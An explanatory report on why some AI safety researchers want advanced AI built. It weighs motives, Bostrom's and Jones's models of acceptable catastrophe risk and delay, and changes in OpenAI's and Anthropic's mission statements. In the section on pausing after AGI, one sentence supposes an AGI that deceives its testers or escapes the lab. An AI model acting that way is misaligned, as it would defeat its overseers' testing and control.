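# AI safety researchers who want advanced AI built for its benefits

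## Who these researchers are and how a motive can be known

Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also want advanced AI built, chiefly because they expect it to cure diseases, speed up science and end poverty. This report refers to them as pro-building safety researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July 2026, opens with this hope, that AI could help create "a dramatically better future".

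Their position can look self-defeating, because most people who think a technology might end in catastrophe avoid it or campaign against it rather than help build it. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the company is in a "peculiar position": its leaders believe AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, yet they develop it. Askell and Carlsmith call this "a calculated bet" rather than a contradiction.

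People can make the same bet for different reasons, though. Someone who builds AI only because rivals are building it would be relieved if everyone stopped, while someone who builds it to help cure diseases would count a permanent stop as a great loss. Both could work on the same team and sign the same statement.

### What the main terms mean

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on an agenda for AI safety research in 2026. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, confine it to technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". They sort that work into four areas:

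- risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how severe the harms are
- development, which covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result
- control, meaning monitoring a system after release and stepping in where necessary
- societal resilience, or preparing the rest of society for failures and misuse.

Alignment means getting an AI system to have the behaviour, goals and values its makers intended. Policy research falls outside the agenda, although many people who do it also see themselves as working on AI safety.

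A person can do all of this without wanting powerful AI to exist. The agenda's contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a member of ControlAI. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and science at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers pictured something far too small. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, which showed that the change following the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. When safety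 researchers who want advanced AI built speak of its benefits, they often mean benefits on that scale, and they fear dangers of a similar size.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) applied the term to five companies: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

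People use the words for slowing down AI development loosely. A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI, with no fixed end. A pause lasts for a limited time or until some stated condition is met. The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. According to the forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, the signatories wanted labs to immediately stop training any system stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months.

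Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains how this might work. A lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, and a pacing rule changes that division. One proposal Gan discusses, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would reserve at least 70 percent for customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Another would have a lab's researchers work with models nine months old, so that AI speeds up their research less. Gan also counts a temporary pause as a form of pacing, but it is useful to distinguish slowing from pausing because many people favour one and oppose the other.

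### Between accelerationism and restraint

Accelerationists (often written e/acc, for "effective accelerationism") believe technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible with little or no restriction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is a well-known example. Restraint-minded researchers work on AI risk and want governments or labs to halt, ban or long delay the most advanced AI until someone has shown it to be safe. Pro-building safety researchers are somewhere between these two groups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this position in a 19,000-word essay, where Semafor reported that he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks.

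Whether to build advanced AI and how fast to build it are separate questions, so placing researchers on a line between two ends is a bit misleading. A person can want superintelligence very much and still think that the next two years should go to safety work. The July 2026 signatories asked for the means to slow development, and many of them build AI for a living. A researcher who favors restraint may be happy for advanced AI to arrive once it has been proven safe. That researcher and a pro-building colleague who supports a pause may disagree only about how long to wait and how much proof is enough.

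The hope for cures doesn't distinguish the middle position either, since accelerationists share it. Finding where these groups differ requires examining their beliefs one by one.

### Two kinds of belief

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on expertise and international policy, studied what he called epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts who influence governments when governments are unsure what to do. The members share a policy aim, standards for what counts as knowledge, and two kinds of belief. Principled beliefs are about what is right or worth having, and give a reason to act. Causal beliefs are about what leads to what, and connect a policy with its likely results.

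No experiment could refute the principled belief that ending a deadly disease would justify some risk, but the causal belief that an AI system this capable would probably escape its developers' control might turn out to be false next year.

Haas used the distinction to sort groups. Members of an epistemic community share beliefs of both kinds. Members of a profession share many causal beliefs but not values. Economists as a whole are a profession, whereas Keynesians may form an epistemic community. Members of interest groups and social movements share principles or interests but not an account of causes. His example is the dispute over how to manage whaling, which involved whale scientists, managers in the whaling industry and environmental campaigners. Haas argued that if evidence overturned the scientists' causal beliefs, the scientists would withdraw from the policy debate but the interest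 groups would stay in it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who classed AI safety as an epistemic community. They found close-knit networks with their own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members would all come to think alike. But if researchers who favor building advanced AI and those who favor restraint disagree about the central causal questions, the label fits the field as a whole rather badly. On Haas's scheme, they would be two epistemic communities or something closer to a social movement.

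Two people who want the same thing can still take very different positions because they disagree about what causes what. Gan's model of AI development gives a numerical example. Its scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of a catastrophic loss of control below a ceiling and to delay development by at most 12 months, because a foreign rival would catch up after that. Development can therefore take up to 30 months.

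Without any protection, the danger from the last model in the scenario is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Gan calculates that if every chip in the lab were used for safety research, one halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2 months, which fits into 30 months. But the 2.9-month figure rests on a guess about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

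Two researchers can want the same cures and refuse to exceed the same ceiling, yet support different policies. One accepts Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research. She can support a plan in which the lab spends 7.5 months on safety research alone and then develops AI at its old pace; customers lose about 4 percent of the value they would have had over five years. Her colleague thinks safety research is half as productive, so for him the 17 months become 34, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. If he keeps the ceiling, he has to give up the deadline, and he will ask for a much longer stop than she does. They have the same values and disagree about how productive safety research is, but an observer who knew only their policies might conclude that she cares more about the sick and he cares more about survival.

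Two people who agree that a project carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe may still disagree about whether to accept it, and more evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement. One may accept the risk for the sake of people who are dying now, while the other thinks no one has the right to take such a chance with everybody's life.

### Three reasons to build

Beliefs of both kinds enter into the reasons people have for building AI, and at least three such reasons need separating.

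The benefits reason is that AI's potential benefits are worth having. The inevitability reason is that others will build it anyway, so careful people should take part. Askell and Carlsmith write that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have labs focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. A person can accept the inevitability reason without liking AI at all. It depends on a causal belief about rivals, set out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer.

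The third reason is personal. The work pays well, carries status and is, for many, the most interesting problem they will ever encounter. From outside, it is hard to tell this motive apart from the other two, partly because money and mission favor the same choices. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission, since it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. A company can also face financial pressure even if its staff are not greedy. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors who back commitments of that size are betting that the company will move fast, whatever its staff would prefer.

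Asking whether a researcher would want advanced AI built if nobody else were building it helps distinguish the benefits reason from the inevitability reason. The question doesn't come from a survey or theory; it is a way to interpret what people have written and done. A researcher motivated only by inevitability should answer no, because there would be no rivals to pre-empt, while one motivated by the benefits should answer yes, and may add that the work could go more slowly without rivals.

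In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith think that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably approach advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They also write of AI's "enormous benefits". This most likely means they would still want it built, but more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. However, they don't say whether such a civilization would build it at all.

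People can answer the question without giving anything up, and the situation it describes is so remote that they may not know their own answer. It also doesn't help identify the personal reason, since someone who loves the work would say yes too. Haas's point about the whale scientists is more useful for that. Suppose a researcher supports building AI because she believes safety work can keep pace, and strong evidence then shows that it can't. Her view of what labs should do ought to change if she is driven by her values, but if she is driven by salary or prestige, she will probably find a new argument for carrying on.

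### What the evidence can reveal

No one can observe a motive directly, and each kind of evidence has its own weakness. Formal arguments about what people lose if AI is delayed show what follows from a given value, such as how much risk a person should accept if only people alive today count, but they can't show that anyone builds AI because of those arguments. Mission statements record what a lab's founders were willing to promise in public, but founders write them with recruits and investors in mind, and individual employees don't have to agree with every line.

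Personal essays give the most detail about researchers' reasons, but researchers choose to write them, usually after taking the job, and people are good at finding reasons for choices they have already made. Defensive acceleration means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that endanger them. People who write about it have to name what they want built first, which is harder to fake than general enthusiasm for progress. Work by researchers who favor restraint serves as a comparison, because if they value the same cures, valuing cures cannot explain why others favor building.

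Surveys reach more people, but their wording is fixed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks, a view common among safety researchers, academics and industry staff. Someone could agree with that statement whether they want advanced AI built soon or never. Interviewers can ask which, and anonymity makes it easier to answer frankly. But when Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed about the automation of AI research, only 25 agreed, and the other 157 may well think differently. The team had found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations.

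Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to dismiss than words, though observers still have to interpret them. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to ask openly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that only days earlier the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The call is consistent with both a sincere fear of losing control of AI and a leading company's wish to keep its lead. Self-interest is a less likely explanation when a researcher gives up shares in such a company or turns down a job there. An observer then knows that money was not decisive, but still has to find out whether the researcher wanted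 AI built more carefully or not built at all.

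## Formal arguments about the cost of delay and acceptable risk

Some philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how large a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for AI's benefits. They quantify what people might gain from AI and what they lose by waiting. Their answers range from about 2 percent to 97 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences over values. None of these figures is a forecast of how dangerous AI will be.

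### Why safety comes first if future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that slow technological progress means losing an enormous number of potential lives. A very advanced civilization could settle other stars and support far more people than Earth can. Until that happens, the stars' energy goes to waste. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second.

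Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, despite the large losses from delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny part of the total, while an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects) loses nearly all of it. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of that time, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom estimated that one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". The delays that people can bring about last years or decades, so for someone who counts all future people equally, almost any reduction in risk justifies the wait.

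Waiting carries some risk even for somewho reasons this way, because a war or an engineered pandemic might end civilization before advanced AI is built. That risk should be compared with the danger of building AI sooner, but it doesn't justify rushing.

Near the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom asked what changes on a person-affecting view, which considers how an act affects particular people, usually those alive now, and not people who might never exist. A civilization that carefully reaches the stars in 500 years does nothing for anyone alive today. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives, so speed matters as well as safety. Bostrom did not calculate this balance until 2026.

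### The 97 percent figure

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate when superintelligence should be developed. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. The patient may die during the operation but will die without it, and about 170,000 people die every day that superintelligence is delayed.

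His simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (just over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. A person who faced that risk every year would live for about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years, on average. Launching also carries a probability x that everybody dies at once. It raises life expectancy if

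(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If people have 40 years left on average now, and would have 1,400 if advanced AI were built and they survived, then building it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97.1 percent. Even at a 90 percent risk, they could expect another 140 years of life on average, over three times the current 40.

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a few thousand billionaires got it, average life expectancy would hardly rise and almost no risk would be worth taking.

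Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter there pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows that the risk figure could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Read that way, the formula treats a 97 percent chance of extinction the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years, a trade almost everyone would call monstrous.

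Bostrom replied that it would risk being "highly misleading" to say the model shows a 97 percent risk to be acceptable. The model shows only that going ahead would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery leaves its winners and losers with extremely unequal lives.

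He is right about what the model shows, but his wording is less careful. He headed the list of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", and he writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, reproduced the abstract in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance, but his warning that the analysis supports no particular policy appears only in the body of the paper.

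The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Full speed ahead!* that the thought of policymakers getting hold of Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He called the paper's restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause", since it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that he chose to work out and publish. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted on LessWrong that people would repeat the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible, and said he had no comparative advantage as an "on message" communicator.

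### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting, as a patient might postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. During the wait, safety research makes launching advanced AI less dangerous, but people keep dying at the ordinary rate, which he sets at 2.5 percent a year.

Write m₀ for that death rate, m₁ for the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r for the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Life expectancy is then the years people live before the launch, plus the years after it multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. It is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

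(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Roughly, people should wait as long as another year of safety research removes more danger than another year of ordinary mortality adds. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the formula gives an acceptable risk of 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. Risk takes about eight months to fall to that level from 20 percent, and 9.4 years from 50 percent.

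Under the formula, the acceptable risk is higher when safety research is slower, because waiting gains people less. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, they should launch once the risk is 69 percent or lower. If it removes half the risk each year, they should wait until the risk falls to 3.4 percent. With no progress at all, the acceptable risk is again 97 percent.

The eight-month answer is not very firm, because a delay of a few years changes life expectancy little in that example. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and launching at the best moment gives about 1,121. Waiting three years would lower each person's life expectancy by only about eight years and would bring the risk below 15 percent. Another LessWrong commenter re-ran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They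 would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent, and could still expect to live for 1,008 years.

Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. In the table below, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waiting times are Bostrom's and assume that safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year. The thresholds follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
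|---|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting, which means valuing a year less the further off it is, has the largest effect on the threshold. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, so people should risk much less for it. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the longer life is worth about 65 years and the threshold rises again.

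The last row accounts for risk aversion: most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics, on which twice as much life is worth only about 1.7 times as much, so the coin flip isn't worth taking. The curve also favors somewhat more caution about AI, but the best waiting times are still months or years, not generations.

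### Fast to the capability, slow to release

In the models so far, people can launch whenever they like. But nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

He expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5 percent of the risk a year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70 percent a year for just under four months, then drops to 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause lasts a little over nine months. If it is 50 percent, the best pause lasts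 1.3 years, ending exactly when the two fast periods are over.

If someone could also bring AGI forward, the best plan for both of those starting risks would be to have AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would then come 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise would have.

His case for speed in the first stage depends heavily on a burst of safety progress in the second, which nobody has observed. In these models, all the danger from AGI itself also comes at launch. Someone who thinks an AGI might deceive its testers or escape from the lab during the pause would consider the pause dangerous too, and would have much less reason to hurry to reach it.

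Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows how risky the system is but researchers can test it. The riskier a system is, the more likely it is to fail each test. Developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In a scenario with AGI five years away and somewhat faster safety research, testing lengthens the average pause by about a year and a half and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge change their plans in response to the results.

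People could reasonably wait much longer for AGI if cures could come without it. Bostrom says it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years without AGI, since most people alive today could then expect to see the launch. He doubts that weaker AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But a researcher who expects narrower AI to produce most of the cures can value those cures as much as Bostrom does and still see little need to hurry superintelligence.

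His support for pausing also depends on how the pause happens. He worries that an early pause would make people unwilling to pause again later, that a pause with a military exemption would push the work into weapons programs, and that a temporary ban would become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading lab to spend some of its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead.

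### Who is missing from the calculation

All of these results leave out people who don't exist yet. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued there that public decisions can't sensibly be based on concern for the living alone. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he wrote, they would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also objected that Bostrom states conclusions, such as the surgery comparison, without qualification when they hold only for someone who accepts the person-affecting view.

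Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse that view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it helps to work out separately what each part implies. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments don't weigh future people equally, but said that caring less about them is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The commenter's recalculation supports Habryka, because in it people who give future generations even limited weight wait years longer.

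At least some people sincerely hold this view. One commenter welcomed the paper, saying that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including LessWrong readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress, and that the community avoids seriously weighing this harm.

Kulveit's main complaint was that a count of life-years, even one adjusted for quality, leaves out other things living people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for aging parents is a reason to move faster, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had put off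 and might never write.

Life-expectancy calculations leave out something many people care about a great deal. Häggström suspects that the average person would accept less than a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. If he is right, anyone who launches advanced AI on the basis of these calculations is overruling the people they are supposed to benefit.

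His other objection is about consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. On LessWrong he said that one can analyze the trade-offs without settling who should decide, and that the decision will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process. Both statements may be true, but neither explains what would entitle a lab to take the risk.

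Bostrom himself points out a further problem with the surgery comparison, which is that surgery involves one patient, while a launch affects many people with different interests. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better, while young and healthy people are better off waiting for lower risk. He argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favors speed. But a launch date chosen to suit an 80-year-old with cancer would impose extra risk on her grandchildren.

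### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks a similar question about income. He imagines a planner choosing when to switch off a powerful AI system. Each year the system runs, incomes grow by 10 percent and there is a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone.

In Jones's model, each additional year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This ratio starts at about six and rises toward ten as people get richer, because they value additional consumption less relative to staying alive.

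How fast the ratio rises depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, where every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the curvature parameter is 1 and the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten. By then incomes are about 55 times higher, and the planner has accepted a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If the parameter is 2, she stops after four and a half years, with incomes 57 percent higher, having accepted a risk of about 4 percent. If it is 3, she stops after less than two and a half years and accepts about 2 percent. The AI system is equally productive and dangerous in all three cases. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, she would never turn it on.

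Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer, and finds that this justifies taking far more risk than economic growth alone does. Someone who is already rich gains little from more income, but another year of healthy life may be worth as much to them as the one before. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and people discount the future by 1 percent a year, their remaining lives are worth 67 discounted years instead of 50. They would then break even at a 25 percent risk of extinction, even if the extra income were worth nothing to them.

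The results can also depend on details that few readers would check. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to study when pausing AI is worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported that, because of an error, his code had found a locally best answer instead of the best one overall. When he corrected the error, he found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

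Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a much lower figure without using a model. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for humanity learning the answers to its greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2 percent. His number concerns knowledge rather than longer lives, so it doesn't contradict Bostrom's or Jones's. It is more direct evidence about motives than either of theirs, because a safety researcher at a frontier lab was stating the risk he himself would accept. However, it is only one person's tentative view.

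### Which steps are value judgments

No measurement could settle whether future people should count, whether a year of life in 2100 matters less than one now, or whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives. These are value judgments. Bostrom's decision to maximize expected years of life is one too, so a person could accept every number in his paper and still refuse any gamble that might end humanity.

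The starting risk is an estimate, and the speed of safety research is a guess, as it was in Gan's model. The 1,400-year lifespan is also an estimate. Current death rates are well known, but the figure depends on a guess that superintelligence could stop aging.

How quickly the value of extra years declines is partly an empirical question and partly an ethical one. Economists have measured how people trade off the length and quality of ordinary lives, but nobody has measured how people would value more years after living for centuries. Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether a government should act on it.

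Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 20 percent today and that safety research removes a tenth of it each year. The first counts only people alive now and, in Bostrom's basic model, would wait eight months to launch. The second counts all future people equally and, by the exchange rate in Bostrom's 2003 paper and ignoring other dangers, would wait about 160 years. Better data on AI could not resolve their disagreement. Now suppose both count only the living and put the risk at 50 percent, but one thinks safety research removes 1 percent of it a year and the other thinks 10 percent. The one who thinks 1 percent would launch now, and the other would wait more than nine years. A few years of results from safety research might resolve this second disagreement.

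## What lab mission statements and founding documents say

Anyone who joins a frontier lab agrees to work toward a published mission. The mission statements and the documents explaining them are much less precise than Bostrom's or Jones's models, but labs have used them to tell recruits and the public why they build AI and, in a few places, when they would stop.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

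In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter does not mention curing diseases or ending poverty. OpenAI's only promises about benefits were that they would reach everyone and that it would not help anyone use AGI to concentrate power unduly.

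OpenAI's goal was AGI that benefits everyone, and who built it mattered less. It would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It wanted to be at the cutting edge because it thought policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It did not argue that others would build AGI anyway.

In the best-known passage of its Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

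Suppose a lab that OpenAI trusts has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. Under the clause, OpenAI would stop racing and help. With one less rival, the other lab could take more time over testing, but it might also finish sooner with OpenAI's people and computers. If the leading lab were careless, or if OpenAI itself were leading, the clause wouldn't apply and OpenAI could keep racing. The promise is about who builds AGI and under how much pressure, so keeping it would not necessarily delay AGI.

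OpenAI did not name anyone to judge whether a rival was careful enough or close enough to success. The probability that a rival will succeed within two years is a matter of opinion, and a company that must give up its main project if a rival qualifies has a strong reason to decide that it doesn't.

Even so, the clause separates motives better than anything else in the Charter, because someone who wants AGI for its benefits loses far less when another careful lab delivers them than someone who works for money or prestige does. The promise put little money at stake in 2018, when OpenAI was a young nonprofit. In April 2026, Desmarais put Anthropic's valuation at $800 billion, on par with OpenAI's (*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, 2026). Stepping aside for a rival would now cost OpenAI's staff and investors a great deal of money.

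OpenAI once presented the clause as a real safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026, sets out five principles but omits the clause in which OpenAI promised to step aside. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes a little too far, since Altman neither repeats the promise nor withdraws it. But in its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) again said that the mission and the five principles guide its work. Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he gives no reason for leaving the clause out.

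Altman's account of the benefits is much fuller than the Charter's. He looks forward to new science, a better quality of life for everyone and "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine". He presents AI as worth having regardless of who else is building it, and his main fear is that a handful of companies will control superintelligence. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That sounds like a conditional pause, but he doesn't say who would decide on it or whether OpenAI would ever stop alone.

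### When "safely" came and went

American nonprofits have to describe their mission in their yearly tax returns, and the tax authorities can use the description to check that an organization still deserves its exemption. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these changes:

- 2016: OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI
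- 2018: it drops a promise to share its plans and capabilities openly
- 2020: it drops "as a whole"
- 2021: it now aims to build general-purpose AI, and to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself
- 2022: it adds "safely", so that the AI it builds "safely benefits humanity"
- 2024: it cuts everything except one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

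The word "safely" appeared in only two of OpenAI's tax returns, for 2022 and 2023, although all its returns before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form. The 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* has the full wording.

OpenAI's tax return for 2024 became public in November 2025. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the management professor Ebrahim noted that its mission statement no longer included the word "safely", and that the change coincided with OpenAI becoming a business increasingly focused on profit. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) also linked the deletion to the restructuring.

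OpenAI's new mission sentence is almost word for word the one in its 2018 Charter, which also lacked the word "safely". OpenAI therefore did not invent a less safe mission in 2024, though the timing of the change is suggestive. The tax return omits the rest of the Charter, including its section on long-term safety.

"Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was probably the more important of the two phrases OpenAI cut. It had been in every tax return since 2016, and a company that answers to investors could hardly keep it. The 2018 deletion is easier to defend, because OpenAI said in that year's Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published.

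### Anthropic's preference for slower progress

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) opens by explaining that the founders started the company because they thought AI's impact might match that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they weren't confident it would go well. It hardly mentions specific benefits. The closest it comes is a remark that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was already speeding up biology.

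The case for building advanced AI is mainly about research. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need the largest models because some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well those methods work as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic argued, only people who have studied them will be able to prove it.

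All of these are causal beliefs, and someone with no interest in AI's benefits could hold every one of them. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety researchers who build frontier models may speed up the technology they fear. To limit this risk, the company generally did not publish its capabilities work. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released a version only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

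Anthropic wrote in its forecast that it "might prefer it" if AI progress slowed enough to make the transition more manageable, "taking place over centuries rather than years or decades".

In Bostrom's model, the average living person has about 40 years left, so nearly everyone alive today would die before a transition lasting centuries ended. A researcher who builds AI mainly to find cures that would save her contemporaries can't want that. Wanting a transition that long makes more sense for someone who gives a lot of weight to future generations or cares most about people staying in control.

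The wording is loose, though, and Anthropic dropped the idea in the same sentence, saying it had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It treated the pace of AI as outside its control. That view was easier to accept in 2023 than it is now that Anthropic helps set the pace.

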